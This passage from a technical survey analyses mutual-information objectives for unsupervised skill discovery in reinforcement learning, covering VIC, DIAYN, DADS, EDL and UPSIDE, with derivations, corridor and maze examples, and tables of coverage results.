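The agent in the block world can occupy at most 36 cells, so it had to move blocks to get beyond ln 36 = 3.58 nats. Early in training it learned only to go to different cells, and later it also learned to push the blocks. Here the objective did lead an agent to control other objects as well as its own position, but in a very small world where the agent soon runs out of new places to stand.

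Two further tests added randomness that the agent could not control. In the first, two objects moved at random through the four rooms, which did not change the mutual information the agent achieved. In the second, the agent saw a picture of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, but the environment randomly chose the handwritten example of each digit from many. There were 3.6 billion possible pictures but only 100 pairs of digits. The agent reached 4.6 nats, equivalent to 99.5 end states, so the algorithm had measured the agent's control over the digits without including the variation in handwriting. A state-entropy reward computed from the pictures would have included that variation too.

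Gregor and colleagues also returned to the comparison with fixed sequences, this time in noisy grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. The last two columns give the effective number of end states:

| Noisy grid | Moves | Sequence fixed in advance | Policy that observes the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
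| Four rooms, size 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

Observing the state matters more in the larger grids, where errors have longer to build up. Even so, noise from the pushes reduced the number of end states in the four-room grid of size 25 from about 403 to 46.

In a final proof-of-principle test, the experimenters placed a reward in one cell of a smaller four-room grid. Agents that had first trained without a task learned to collect it much faster than an agent with no prior training.

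### Bias when moves have random outcomes

Kwon found that the implicit reward is biased in environments where the same move can have different results. Kwon defines the skill as the whole trajectory, including the states along the way. The mutual information between this trajectory and the final state then has a second part, which the original reward leaves out:

$$\sum_{t}\ln\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid \text{history},\,a_t,\,s_f)}{p(s_{t+1}\mid \text{history},\,a_t)}$$

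This part is large if the agent needed a particular random outcome to reach its final state. Leaving it out makes such states look less valuable, and the error accumulates over the trajectory, so it is largest for distant states. Kwon's first remedy learns the transition probabilities, which requires knowing the number of states in advance. The second approximates those probabilities with a mixture of bell curves and doesn't need that number.

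In environments without randomness, the original algorithm and both corrected ones quickly reached the maximum. In simple random environments, only the corrected ones did. In a 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms and random outcomes, the original algorithm failed to reach the far rooms, while the mixture version reached all of them. Kwon then added a task reward of 100 for one special room and 1 for any other. The original algorithm learned a suboptimal strategy, while the mixture version learned the best one, which is to head for the special room and enter the nearest ordinary room if random outcomes make the special one unreachable.

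However, the correction changes what counts as control. Suppose an agent has only one action, which sends it at random to one of ten states. The original reward is zero, because there is no choice for π_q to infer. Kwon's reward is ln 10 = 2.30 nats, although the agent controls nothing. Under Kwon's definition, the mutual information always equals the entropy of the final states, whatever causes them. The corrected algorithm gets further in noisy environments but loses the protection against random pictures that the original had in the digit test.

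### DIAYN's three changes

DIAYN goes back to an explicit list of skills and changes VIC in three ways. It keeps the prior uniform, it has the discriminator predict the skill from every state and not only the last, and it makes each skill act as randomly as it can while staying recognisable. Eysenbach and colleagues credit these changes for DIAYN's success with simulated robots, which are much more complex than VIC's grids. The full objective is

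$$\mathcal{F}=I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)$$

where A is the agent's action. The first term rewards skills that an observer can recognise from states. The second rewards random behaviour across the whole skill set. The last term penalises skills that differ in their actions within the same state, because such a difference may have no visible effect. Their example is a robot arm gripping a cup: if the cup does not move, an observer cannot tell how hard the arm is gripping. Since I(A;Z|S) equals H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), two terms cancel and leave

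$$\mathcal{F}=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

With a uniform prior over N skills, H(Z) is fixed at its maximum, ln N. DIAYN uses the discriminator's reward to lower H(Z|S), and soft actor-critic's action-entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.1, to raise the last term.

The reward at each step is again ln q(z|s) − ln p(z), but −ln p(z) is now a constant. Without this constant, the reward could never be above zero, and the agent would do best to end the episode quickly, for example by falling over. With 50 skills, the constant adds 3.91 nats to every step and makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. DIAYN therefore also rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing the constant in environments where ending early is desirable.

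Rewarding every state gives the agent feedback much more often, and skills can still share part of their route because the agent maximises total reward over the episode. In one test, the agent started in a hallway that opened into a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway, where they earned little reward, and separated in the room.

Rewarding every state does not by itself encourage skills to travel far. In the corridor, two skills that walk to cells 1 and 9 earn nothing in the start cell and 0.69 nats in each of the next four, or 2.77 in total. Two skills that step to cells 4 and 6 and stay there earn the same total. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that the random actions provide the missing incentive, because a skill that acts at random must stay far from the others to avoid a chance move into a state where the discriminator confuses them.

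### What the gridworld proof establishes

The test of this argument uses a square grid with N cells on each side. The agent can move in four directions and stays in place if it walks into a wall. It has two skills, one that wanders evenly over the top half of the grid and one that wanders evenly over the bottom half.

If action randomness has no weight, no other pair of skills can do better than this one. The skill can always be identified from the cell, so H(Z|S) is zero, and H(Z) is at its maximum of ln 2. Any two skills that never share a cell do equally well, including two that each stay in a different corner.

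When the objective also rewards random actions, a skill gains something from having territory. It can choose freely among all four moves except in the row next to the other skill's half, where one move would take it across. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that, on an N-by-N grid, the even split therefore scores within ln 4/(2N) of the highest conceivable score. This gap is at most 0.09 nats on an 8-by-8 grid and shrinks as the grid grows. They call the even split the "unique optimum", but their proof shows only that it is one of many optima without the randomness term and close to optimal with it.

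The same calculation suggests that the pressure to spread is weak. Suppose one skill wanders only along the top row of the 8-by-8 grid and another only along the bottom row, so that together they visit a quarter of the cells. Each has a forbidden move in every cell, so they score 0.26 nats less than the even split. At the weight of 0.1 that DIAYN uses in practice, the difference is only 0.026 nats, compared with the 0.69 nats that skills gain by being recognisable. Skills that cover the whole grid do score higher, but by so little that noise in training could easily hide the difference.

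The proof also suggests that DIAYN favours short borders, such as a line across the narrow side of a rectangle or a doorway between two rooms, because cells along a border restrict the agent's choice.

Eysenbach and colleagues varied the weight on randomness for a point moving in a two-dimensional box. With little randomness, the skills went far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. More randomness made each skill visit a wider variety of states, and still more made the skills hard to tell apart. In this test, randomness seems to have widened the area each skill covered around its path more than it lengthened the path.

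DIAYN's form of the reward is still used. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the uniform prior and the same bound but trains several discriminators, each of which receives a different part of the robot's observations and computes its own reward.

### Why learned priors collapse

Eysenbach and colleagues fixed the prior because a learned one soon concentrated on a few skills. Their learned prior set p(z) in proportion to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of ln q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. If the discriminator recognises one skill with 90% confidence and another with 30%, the program samples the first three times as often. The first skill then trains more and becomes easier to recognise, so the program samples it even more often. The second hardly trains and has little chance to become distinct. Eysenbach and colleagues call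 this the Matthew effect, a sociologist's term for how recognition in science goes to those who already have it.

The effective number of skills, e^{H(Z)}, measures the collapse. It is always 50 with a fixed prior over 50 skills, but in three simulated environments it fell by about a factor of ten when the prior was learned.

The update rule is sound when the skills no longer change, because repeating it with an accurate discriminator is then the standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which finds the prior with the highest mutual information. During training, however, the skills are still learning, and the rule adjusts each skill's probability according to its present behaviour. In the earlier example of three skills, two of which end in the same state, a uniform prior gives each duplicate a reward of ln(3/2) = 0.41 nats, which would rise to ln 3 = 1.10 nats if that skill found an end state of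 its own. A learned prior can drop one of the duplicates without reducing the current mutual information, but the dropped skill then never gets the practice it would need to find a new end state.

This result is weaker evidence about VIC than the comparison suggests, because the "VIC" that Eysenbach and colleagues tested was DIAYN with a learned prior, not Gregor and colleagues' own algorithm. Gregor and colleagues had fixed the prior in their 30-skill grid, and their largest results came from the implicit version, which has no list of skills to collapse. The experiment does show that learning a prior over a list of skills is risky while the skills are still being learned. *IR-VIC* (2019), which builds on VIC, keeps its skill prior fixed and cites DIAYN for this choice.

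### DADS and predictable transitions

A third method, DADS, tells skills apart by their transitions from one state to the next, and not by single states as VIC and DIAYN do, a comparison that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) also draws. DADS comes from Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, and it uses the forward form of the objective:

$$I(s';z\mid s)=H(s'\mid s)-H(s'\mid s,z)$$

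Here s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The first term is high when the skill set as a whole produces many different transitions from the same state. The second is low when the next state is easy to predict for anyone who knows the skill. Instead of a discriminator, DADS trains a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state. The reward compares the model's prediction for the running skill with its average prediction for L skills drawn from the prior:

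$$r=\ln\frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}q(s'\mid s,z_i)}$$

Suppose one corridor skill always walks right and another always walks left. A step from cell 5 to cell 6 has probability 1 under the first skill and 0 under the second. The average probability is 1/2, so the reward for that step is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, the same as when a discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct skill.

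The practical reward differs from the exact objective after the first step. Only the skill that walks right ever reaches cell 7, so the cell already identifies the skill. The next move adds no information, and the exact objective gives no reward for it. The practical reward's denominator, however, is computed as if all skills were equally likely in every state, so the model has to predict what the left-walking skill would do in cell 7, where it has never been. If the model predicts a step to the left, the agent receives another 0.69 nats for continuing to the right.

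This approximation can reward an agent for continuing to move. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) notes that DADS predicts the change in state, and that this favours walking in different directions when the state includes the robot's position. If the model treats all cells alike, a skill that stands still in cell 4 and one that stands still in cell 6 both produce a change of zero, so neither is rewarded. DADS then favours the two walkers, whereas VIC and DIAYN reward both pairs equally. With this approximation, the reward is also no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the mutual information, because replacing the true p(s′|s,z) with a model can only lower the estimate, but replacing p(s′|s) can raise it.

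Sharma and colleagues note that rewarding predictability discourages a simulated runner from flipping over, because the landing is hard to predict. They also trained the four-legged Ant with DADS and DIAYN, giving the DADS model and the DIAYN discriminator only the Ant's position on the floor. Repeated runs of the same DADS skill stayed much closer together than repeated runs of the same DIAYN skill. A DIAYN skill can end up in many places as long as no other skill goes there, and in practice the discriminator's reward does little to narrow this range. Low variance matters because DADS is meant to let a planner use the trained model to predict where a series of skills will lead.

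Later methods use the forward form for another reason, which is to improve exploration. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on contrastive skill discovery, a family of methods that maximise H(S) explicitly for this purpose. The two forms of mutual information are equal, so an exact optimiser would find the same skill sets best under either. The choice matters with trained networks and limited experience, because a discriminator can only reward differences between states the agent has already visited, while an explicit state-entropy term also rewards reaching rare states.

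## What the best possible skill set contains

Some faults of learned skills come from imperfect networks and limited experience, and others come from the objective itself. To isolate the second kind, suppose an agent has unlimited experience, a perfect discriminator and a policy that can represent any behaviour, and that it maximises the mutual information I(S;Z) exactly.

### The ceiling on the score

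With N skills, the mutual information between skills and states is at most ln N. This follows from the reverse form, H(Z) − H(Z|S), because H(Z) is at most ln N and H(Z|S) is at least zero. A skill set reaches ln N if its skills are equally likely and no two of them ever visit the same state. The forward form gives another limit, ln |S|, where |S| is the number of states.

Neither condition depends on distance. In the nine-cell corridor, two skills that end one cell to either side of the start score 0.69 nats, the same as two skills that end at opposite ends of the corridor. If only the final cell counts, all 36 pairs of different final cells get this score. Eight of those pairs are adjacent cells, only one is the two ends of the corridor, and the average distance between paired cells is 3.3 steps.

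Counting every visited state lowers the maximum slightly because all skills share the start state. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) calculate the reduction in *The Geometry of Empowerment* for an environment where each of K skills jumps from the start to its own state and stays there. With later states weighted by γ, an observer sees the start state with probability 1−γ and learns nothing from it, so the maximum is γ ln K. The reduction is the same however far apart the K states are, so counting every state does not reward distance either.

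*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a 10-by-10 grid. An agent with four skills can send each one to a different neighbouring cell and score ln 4 = 1.39 nats, the maximum for four skills, after exploring only four of the hundred cells. With a hundred skills, the maximum would be ln 100, and the agent could reach it only by sending each skill to a different cell. Laskin and colleagues see a problem there too, since the agent would be memorising the grid, but they note that nobody had run into it because existing methods have few skills compared with the number of states.

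How strongly the objective encourages exploration therefore depends on the number of skills relative to the number of states. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) expresses this in terms of entropy. As long as the skill entropy H(Z) is smaller than the state entropy H(S), the objective's maximum is H(Z), however much larger H(S) is. In most robot tasks, even a random policy satisfies this condition. The designer usually has to fix the number of skills before training, and *VendiRL* (2025) warns that if the number is too small, skills can move about aimlessly in regions where an observer can already tell them apart. Adding variables to the state makes this worse, because it creates room for more distinguishable regions while the number of skills stays the same.

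*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) traces the insensitivity to distance to a general property of mutual information. Mutual information depends only on how probabilities match up between skills and states, so relabeling the states, rescaling them or transforming them in any other reversible way does not change it. If every movement of a robot shrank to a thousandth of its size, the exact score would stay the same.

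A discriminator can exploit this property. When z is a continuous vector, a common choice makes the reward, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z-\mu(s)\rVert^{2}$$

where μ(s) is the network's guess at z. Suppose z is a number between 0 and 1 and the robot moves one joint by between 0 and 0.01 radians, in proportion to z. The network only has to multiply the joint angle by 100 to recover z perfectly, and the robot gets the full reward for a movement that is barely visible. Park and colleagues conclude that the objective has infinitely many optima and that training will settle on whichever is easiest to reach. Later objectives put distance into the reward, as Durugkar, Hansen and colleagues (2021) do in *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control*.

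### Equal scores, unequal coverage

Two skill sets can also have the same score even though one visits many more states. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a grid maze. In one set, each skill stays in a single cell. In the other, each skill splits its time equally between two cells that no other skill visits. The table gives the entropies in nats and adds a more extreme case, in which each skill spreads its time over a quarter of a 10-by-10 grid (ignoring the steps it takes to get there).

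| Four equally likely skills | Cells visited | Entropy of all states | Entropy within each skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell each | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Two cells each | 8 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Twenty-five cells each | 100 | 4.61 | 3.22 | 1.39 |

Wandering within a skill cancels out of the mutual information score, just as randomly coloured walls do. The score therefore cannot distinguish a skill that explores a whole room from one that stands still in front of a flickering screen.

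Le Tolguenec and colleagues conclude that mutual information is an ambiguous measure of diversity for an agent meant to explore. When wandering and staying put score equally on mutual information, DIAYN's bonus for random actions favours wandering, but only slightly at the weight used in practice.

### Policies as points in a polytope

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine remove the limit on the number of skills, N, to examine whether having enough of them would solve the problem. In their analysis, the algorithm can assign any probability, including zero, to any policy, and the skills are the policies that end up with a probability above zero.

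Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its state distribution. With three states, every distribution lies in a triangle, and each corner stands for spending all one's time in one state. The rules of the environment usually make some of these distributions unachievable. For instance, an agent that always starts in state one cannot spend all its time in state three. Since any mixture of achievable distributions is also achievable, the achievable points form a convex shape with flat sides, called a polytope. Each corner, or vertex, of the polytope is the state distribution of at least one policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

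The vertices matter because a policy's average reward is the sum of ρ(s)r(s), which is linear in the state distribution. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some vertex, so for every reward that depends only on the state, some optimal policy sits at a vertex. Every vertex is also optimal for some reward. A skill set that contained an optimal policy for every possible task would therefore need one policy at each vertex and no others. Eysenbach and colleagues call finding this set the vertex discovery problem, and they knew of no practical algorithm for it.

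To find out which vertices mutual information selects, they write it as an average divergence:

$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s\mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here ρ(s) is the average state distribution over all skills. The score is high when the skills' state distributions are far from ρ(s), as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

All skills can lie at vertices of the polytope. A skill inside it would be a blend of vertices, and replacing the skill with those vertices would raise the score. Each learned skill is therefore the best policy for some reward, which is an advantage of the objective.

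All skills also have the same divergence from the average, and no achievable policy has a larger one. If one skill diverged more from the average than another, the algorithm could raise the score by moving probability to it.

Equal divergence in turn limits the number of different skills to |S|. The average distribution has |S|−1 free coordinates, because its entries add up to one, and the common divergence is one more unknown. Each skill adds an equation that sets its divergence equal to the common value. Once there are |S| equations, they fix all |S| unknowns, and a further vertex could satisfy its equation only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such coincidences by assuming that the vertices are not "concyclic". Under this assumption, an algorithm with more than |S| values of z will learn duplicates.

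A polytope can have far more vertices than the best skill set has skills, up to |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With nine states and three actions, there can be at most nine skills but up to 3⁹ = 19,683 vertices. The learned skills therefore do not always include every optimal policy, but sometimes they do. If only the final cell counts in the corridor, for example, there are just nine vertices, one for each cell, and the best skill set has a skill for every one.

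### A useful policy with probability zero

The objective may even choose fewer than |S| skills. Suppose that an environment has three states and that the achievable distributions form a triangle with these corners:

- A = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)
- B = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1)
- C = (0.35, 0.35, 0.3)

Policy A spends 80% of its time in state one, and policy B spends 80% of its time in state two. State three is hard to reach, and the best policy for reaching it, C, spends 30% of its time there.

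If A and B each have probability one half, the average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The divergence of A from this average is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}=0.31$$

and by symmetry B's is also 0.31. For C it is

$$2\times 0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.45}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}=0.15$$

C gets probability zero because it is closer to the average than A and B are. On a task that gives a reward of 1 in state three and 0 elsewhere, C would average 0.3 per step, while either of the learned skills would average 0.1.

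Including C lowers the score, because C spends 70% of its time in states that A and B also visit, where it makes the observer's guess harder:

| Skills and their probabilities | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| A and B, one half each | 0.31 |
| A and B, 45% each; C, 10% | 0.29 |
| A, a duplicate of A, and B, one third each | 0.28 |
| A, B and C, one third each | 0.24 |

The third line is relevant to DIAYN, whose skills are always equally likely. With three skills, it cannot give C a probability of zero, but it would still score higher by learning A twice than by learning C. C would be in the best skill set only if it could spend about 40% of its time in state three. The objective selects behaviours with outcomes the agent can reliably produce, so it can leave out a state that is worth visiting but hard to stay in.

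The equal probabilities can also be suboptimal. Ji and colleagues construct an environment with two skills in which the best prior is 40% and 60%, yielding 0.223 nats compared with 0.216 for an even prior. The loss is small in this example, and a continuous z avoids it entirely because the policy can assign a wider range of z values to the skill that should run more often.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Adaptation from Skills*, question the regularity condition. If more than |S| vertices lie at the same divergence from the average, several skill sets can tie for the highest mutual information. In their three-state example, one of these sets is well spread out, while another contains two skills with nearly the same state distribution. To distinguish between such sets, they propose a further measure. It is calculated by finding how much the state reveals about whether each skill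 is running, then taking the lowest value in the set. Vertices like C, which are closer to the average than the chosen skills, still go undiscovered.

Eysenbach and colleagues tried adding the agent's actions to the observer's input. This raises the limit to |S| × |A| skills, but the extra skills may differ only in their actions. In one example with six vertices, the agent found three with or without this addition. Yang and colleagues later described a procedure that in theory finds every vertex. In each round, it learns the policy furthest in Wasserstein distance from all blends of the earlier ones. This distance depends on how far apart states are. The procedure needs one round per vertex, so with thousands of vertices the complete set would be too large to learn or search.

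### The average as a starting point

Eysenbach and colleagues' main theorem is more favourable to mutual information. It is about the average of the skills, which an agent can produce by picking a skill at random in each episode and following it to the end.

The agent plays a game against an adversary. The agent chooses a starting distribution ρ, and the adversary then chooses the reward r that makes adaptation hardest. The agent moves to a new distribution ρ* and is penalized for both its regret, which is the reward it misses compared with the best achievable policy ρ⁺, and the divergence of ρ* from ρ.

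$$\min_{\rho}\max_{r}\min_{\rho^{*}}\Big\{\max_{\rho^{+}}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{+}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^{*}}[r]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^{*}\,\|\,\rho)\Big\}=\max_{p(z)}I(S;Z)$$

By the theorem, the best choice of ρ is the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information, and the worst-case cost then equals the mutual information.

The agent can always move all the way to the best policy ρ⁺, which leaves zero regret, so the sum of its regret and divergence is just the divergence of ρ⁺ from ρ. If the adversary chooses the reward r(s) = ln ρ⁺(s) − ln ρ(s), the agent cannot achieve a lower sum. The adversary will therefore pick the vertex furthest from ρ, and the agent should start from the point whose furthest vertex is as close as possible. By a classic result in information theory, this point is the skills' average distribution at maximum mutual information. The objective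 therefore pulls the average towards the centre of the polytope, even as it pushes the skills themselves apart.

In the triangle example, the starting point is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the worst-case cost is 0.31. If the adversary targets A, the hardest reward is 0.58 in state one, −1.50 in state two and 0 in state three. An agent that did not adapt would miss 0.73 of reward, more than twice the cost of moving to A. Starting from A would be much worse, because the cost of moving to B would be 1.46. The guarantee also covers C, which no skill represents but which can be reached from the average at a cost of only 0.15.

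The adaptation step is highly idealised. It corresponds to one step of natural gradient descent in the space of state distributions, so the agent directly chooses how much time to spend in each state. A real agent has to change its network's weights and find out by trial and error how each change affects the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem leaves out how the agent would collect data, estimate its state distribution or update its policy, and they call the model of adaptation "somewhat unrealistic".

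They also treat each skill as if it had its own parameters. In practice, all the skills share one network, which may be unable to represent some policies. This could leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate pieces. They leave open how this would affect the number of skills or their average.

Yang and colleagues object that practical methods do not start from the average. CIC, for example, spends the first 4,000 steps of a new task trying different values of z, then keeps the skill that earned the most reward and trains it further. The relevant distance for this procedure is from the nearest skill to the best policy. By Yang and colleagues' measure, the divergence of the starting distribution from the target, the distance to C is 0.43 from A or B and 0.12 from the average. An agent that starts from a single skill has no distance to cover if the task suits A or B, but it loses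 the theorem's protection against the task that suits C.

### When distance matters for rewards

Ji and colleagues give a guarantee for agents that pick their best skill. They draw a random reward for each state independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance |S|. On average, the best skill then earns a reward of at least about half the mutual information. A high mutual information score therefore implies some usefulness across random tasks.

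However, the guarantee is only a lower bound, and a skill set with higher mutual information can be less useful. Under these random rewards, the better of A and B earns 0.68 on average. Adding C raises this to 0.72, even though the three skills, when equally likely, have lower mutual information than A and B alone. Ji and colleagues find the same reversal when they compare two start states. From one, the agent can reliably reach either of two outcomes, and from the other it can reach any of three, but with more errors. The first state has higher mutual information but lower average reward.

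The assumption of independent rewards is also crucial. It makes two neighbouring states as likely to differ in reward as two distant ones, so ignoring distance does not make an objective worse. But in most physical tasks, a small change in position changes the reward only slightly. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous environments with smooth rewards, the mutual information can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing among the skills shrinks towards zero.

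For example, a robot could have a hundred skills that stop at a hundred points within a millimetre of each other. If its sensors could tell these points apart, the mutual information between skill and final position would be ln 100 = 4.61 nats. But if the task's reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best and worst skills differ in reward by at most 0.001.

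## Why training stays near familiar states

Even when the best possible skill set would reach distant states, training often produces skills that stop well short of them. Gregor and colleagues noticed one reason when they tested VIC. When the agent enters a new state, the discriminator has not been trained on that state and cannot identify the skill, so the agent earns little reward for going there.

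### What a new state pays

In *Explore, Discover and Learn*, Campos, Trott and colleagues work out how large this disadvantage is. With N equally likely skills, the reward for running skill z in state s is

$$r(s,z)=\ln\rho(z\mid s)+\ln N$$

Here ρ(z|s) is the share of all visits to s that happened under skill z. If only one skill visits a familiar state, its share is 1 and the agent earns ln N, the highest possible reward. If no skill has visited the state, the share is undefined. Campos and colleagues assume the discriminator then assigns every skill equal probability, which makes the reward ln(1/N) + ln N = 0. With ten skills, the agent can earn up to 2.30 nats per step in familiar states and nothing in new ones.

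A designer could instead give the discriminator an extra class for "none of these skills". In an unseen state, the probabilities of the real skills would then approach zero, and the penalty for visiting that state would grow without limit. Campos and colleagues mention this only as an alternative, since earlier methods had no such class.

The forward form, which DADS uses, gives the same result. Its reward depends on the ratio of how often skill z visits a state to the average over all skills. In an unseen state, all these frequencies are zero. To avoid dividing by zero, the same tiny number is added to each, which makes the ratio 1 and the reward 0.

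Suppose two corridor skills have learned to step to different cells, one to cell 4 and the other to cell 6, and stay there. Each earns 0.69 nats for each of its four moves, or 2.77 in total. If the skill in cell 4 walks on to cell 1, it earns 0.69 in cell 4 and nothing in cells 3, 2 and 1. After enough such walks, the discriminator learns that these cells also belong to this skill, and the total returns to 2.77. Walking farther therefore lowers the agent's reward at first and later only restores it, because the objective does not reward distance.

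### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The derivation assumes perfect estimates of how often each skill visits each state, and a uniform guess wherever there is no data. A neural network satisfies neither assumption. Where it has no data, it extrapolates from the states it has seen instead of guessing uniformly.

Plots by Campos and colleagues show that their trained discriminator divided the whole maze into regions, one for each skill, including places no skill had visited. A skill could therefore earn nearly the full reward in some unseen states. With the forward form, the highest reward for some skills was in unexplored areas. Campos and colleagues attribute this to their density model, which assumes that each skill's states follow a bell curve.

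The corridor shows how a bell curve has this effect. If the model centres curves with a standard deviation of one cell on cells 4 and 6, the skill in cell 4 receives a reward of 0.57 nats there, 0.68 in cell 3 and 0.69 in cells 2 and 1. The reward now increases slightly as the skill moves outwards, contrary to the derivation, but nearly all of the increase comes from the first step.

Extrapolation also helps only the skills to which the network assigns a higher probability than a uniform guess would. In any state, the average of ln q(z|s) + ln N over all N skills is at most zero, and it equals zero only if the guess is uniform. A uniform guess is therefore the best case for a randomly chosen skill. Suppose there are ten skills and the network assigns an unseen state to one of them with 90% confidence, dividing the remaining 10% equally. The favoured skill would earn 2.20 nats and each of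 the other nine would lose 2.20, so a randomly chosen skill would lose 1.76 on average. In practice, however, a skill tends to reach new states from the edge of the region it already visits, and the network probably assigns those new states to it.

Trained networks therefore don't reliably assign unseen states a reward of exactly zero, and a zero reward can't be the whole reason skills stay close to the start. By the end of training, many unseen states in Campos and colleagues' maze offered a high reward, yet the skills stayed where they were. A skill could earn the maximum reward just by entering its own region, part of which was already within easy reach.

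Assuming perfect estimates overstates the reward for visiting new states. With perfect estimates, a new state would give a reward of ln N as soon as a single skill had visited it once. A network needs many visits to reach that estimate, and meanwhile the policy trains on a reward that discourages those visits.

The comparison also assumes that the agent already has familiar states where its skill is recognisable. Early in training the skills behave much alike, so even familiar states give little reward. This is probably why DIAYN's skills did leave the hallway in Eysenbach and colleagues' test, since they overlapped there and the agent gave up almost no reward by going on into the room. Overlap near the start can therefore push skills outwards, provided that the agent's random moves first take it to the open space.

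### Ten skills in a maze

A maze with a large first room offers much less of this pressure. Campos and colleagues built a 10-by-10-unit maze of this kind, with narrow gaps between its parts. The agent observed its position but not the walls. It could move almost one unit per step in each direction in episodes of 50 steps, so distance alone did not stop it from crossing the maze.

They trained ten skills with each of two existing approaches, a version of DIAYN without its action-entropy term and a version of DADS without a planner. Most of the skills ended up in different parts of the first room. Together, the skills visited about the same states as a network with random weights. Training sorted the places the agent already reached by chance into groups that a discriminator could recognise, but added hardly any new places.

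Campos and colleagues' own method, EDL, separates exploration from skill learning:

1. Collect a set of states that covers the environment evenly.
2. Train an autoencoder on these states with one code for each skill. Each code comes to represent a region, and the decoder q(s|z) estimates which states belong to it.
3. Train a policy on the reward ln q(s|z), which is highest at the centre of the skill's region.

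The reward stays fixed during step 3. A skill whose region is far away can earn more by getting closer to it, even if no skill has been there yet. SUN, the 2026 method that picks rare but reachable goals, similarly separates finding a target from learning to reach it.

In EDL, the skills spread out because of the states collected in step 1. The mutual information is H(S) − H(S|Z), and step 1 fixes H(S) at a high value, so the policy only has to lower H(S|Z). If the agent has collected all nine corridor cells equally often and has three codes, the codes will divide the corridor into cells 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the skills will go to cells 2, 5 and 8. No skill visits cell 1 or cell 9, so a small number of skills does not give full coverage even when step 1 has covered every cell evenly.

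The best evidence for EDL comes from a simpler maze of 5 by 5 units. Using states collected with state marginal matching, EDL learned skills that spread over the whole maze, while the older methods' skills never reached the right-hand side. Campos and colleagues also moved the starting point in a 12-unit corridor from the centre to the left. The older methods then learned completely different skills, but EDL, using states collected from one starting point, learned similar skills from both positions.

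State marginal matching failed on the hardest maze, the one with narrow gaps. Campos and colleagues attribute this to two known weaknesses of novelty-seeking agents. Such an agent can lose track of a promising area after leaving it, and its random moves can stop it from getting back to a distant place. Campos and colleagues therefore gave EDL an oracle, a program that knows the maze and supplies states from every part of it. The older methods did not have one. EDL's coverage of this maze shows that steps 2 and 3 work when exploration is perfect, but it does not show whether an agent could have found the far rooms itself.

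Even with the oracle, EDL needed another technique, Sibling Rivalry, to avoid getting stuck. The reward increases as the straight-line distance to the target shrinks, so an agent following a skill can stop at a wall with the target on the other side.

### Growing a tree of skills

Knowing where distant states are is less useful when the agent cannot reach them. *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with UPSIDE, which starts new skills where old ones end.

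Each UPSIDE skill has a directed part followed by a random part, both ten steps long in the mazes. The discriminator receives only the states from the random part. The algorithm first trains a small group of skills from the start state. If the discriminator identifies every skill with an average probability above 0.8, the algorithm adds another skill and trains again. Otherwise, it removes the least recognisable skill. The skills that pass become branches of a tree, and the next group starts from the end of one of these branches. To get there, the agent runs the directed parts of all the earlier skills along the branch.

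Skills spread out partly because of random movement. Suppose that two corridor skills go to cells 4 and 6 and then make one random move (left, stay or right). Each ends in cell 5 a third of the time, so their average reward is 0.46 nats. If they go to cells 3 and 7 instead, their final cells never overlap and the reward is 0.69 nats. Moving them further apart doesn't increase the reward. DIAYN's random actions work the same way, but DIAYN gives them a small weight and spreads them over the whole episode.

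The tree moves the starting point outwards, so a new skill has to get only a few steps beyond the end of an earlier one. Random moves can easily find new states at that distance. The algorithm also keeps states from earlier branches in memory, so new skills have to be distinguishable from old ones as well as from each other.

Kamienny and colleagues tested this on two mazes of 50 by 50 units, one of them a larger version of the maze with narrow gaps. They divided each maze into 100 squares and counted how many the learned skills reached after up to ten million steps of training:

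| Method | Squares reached, maze with narrow gaps | Squares reached, U-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 29 | 23 |
| DIAYN, 10 skills | 18 | 15 |
| DIAYN, 50 skills | 30 | 25 |
| EDL with an oracle, 10 skills | 27 | 32 |
| EDL with an oracle, 50 skills | 33 | 52 |
| DIAYN skills in a tree | 38 | 50 |
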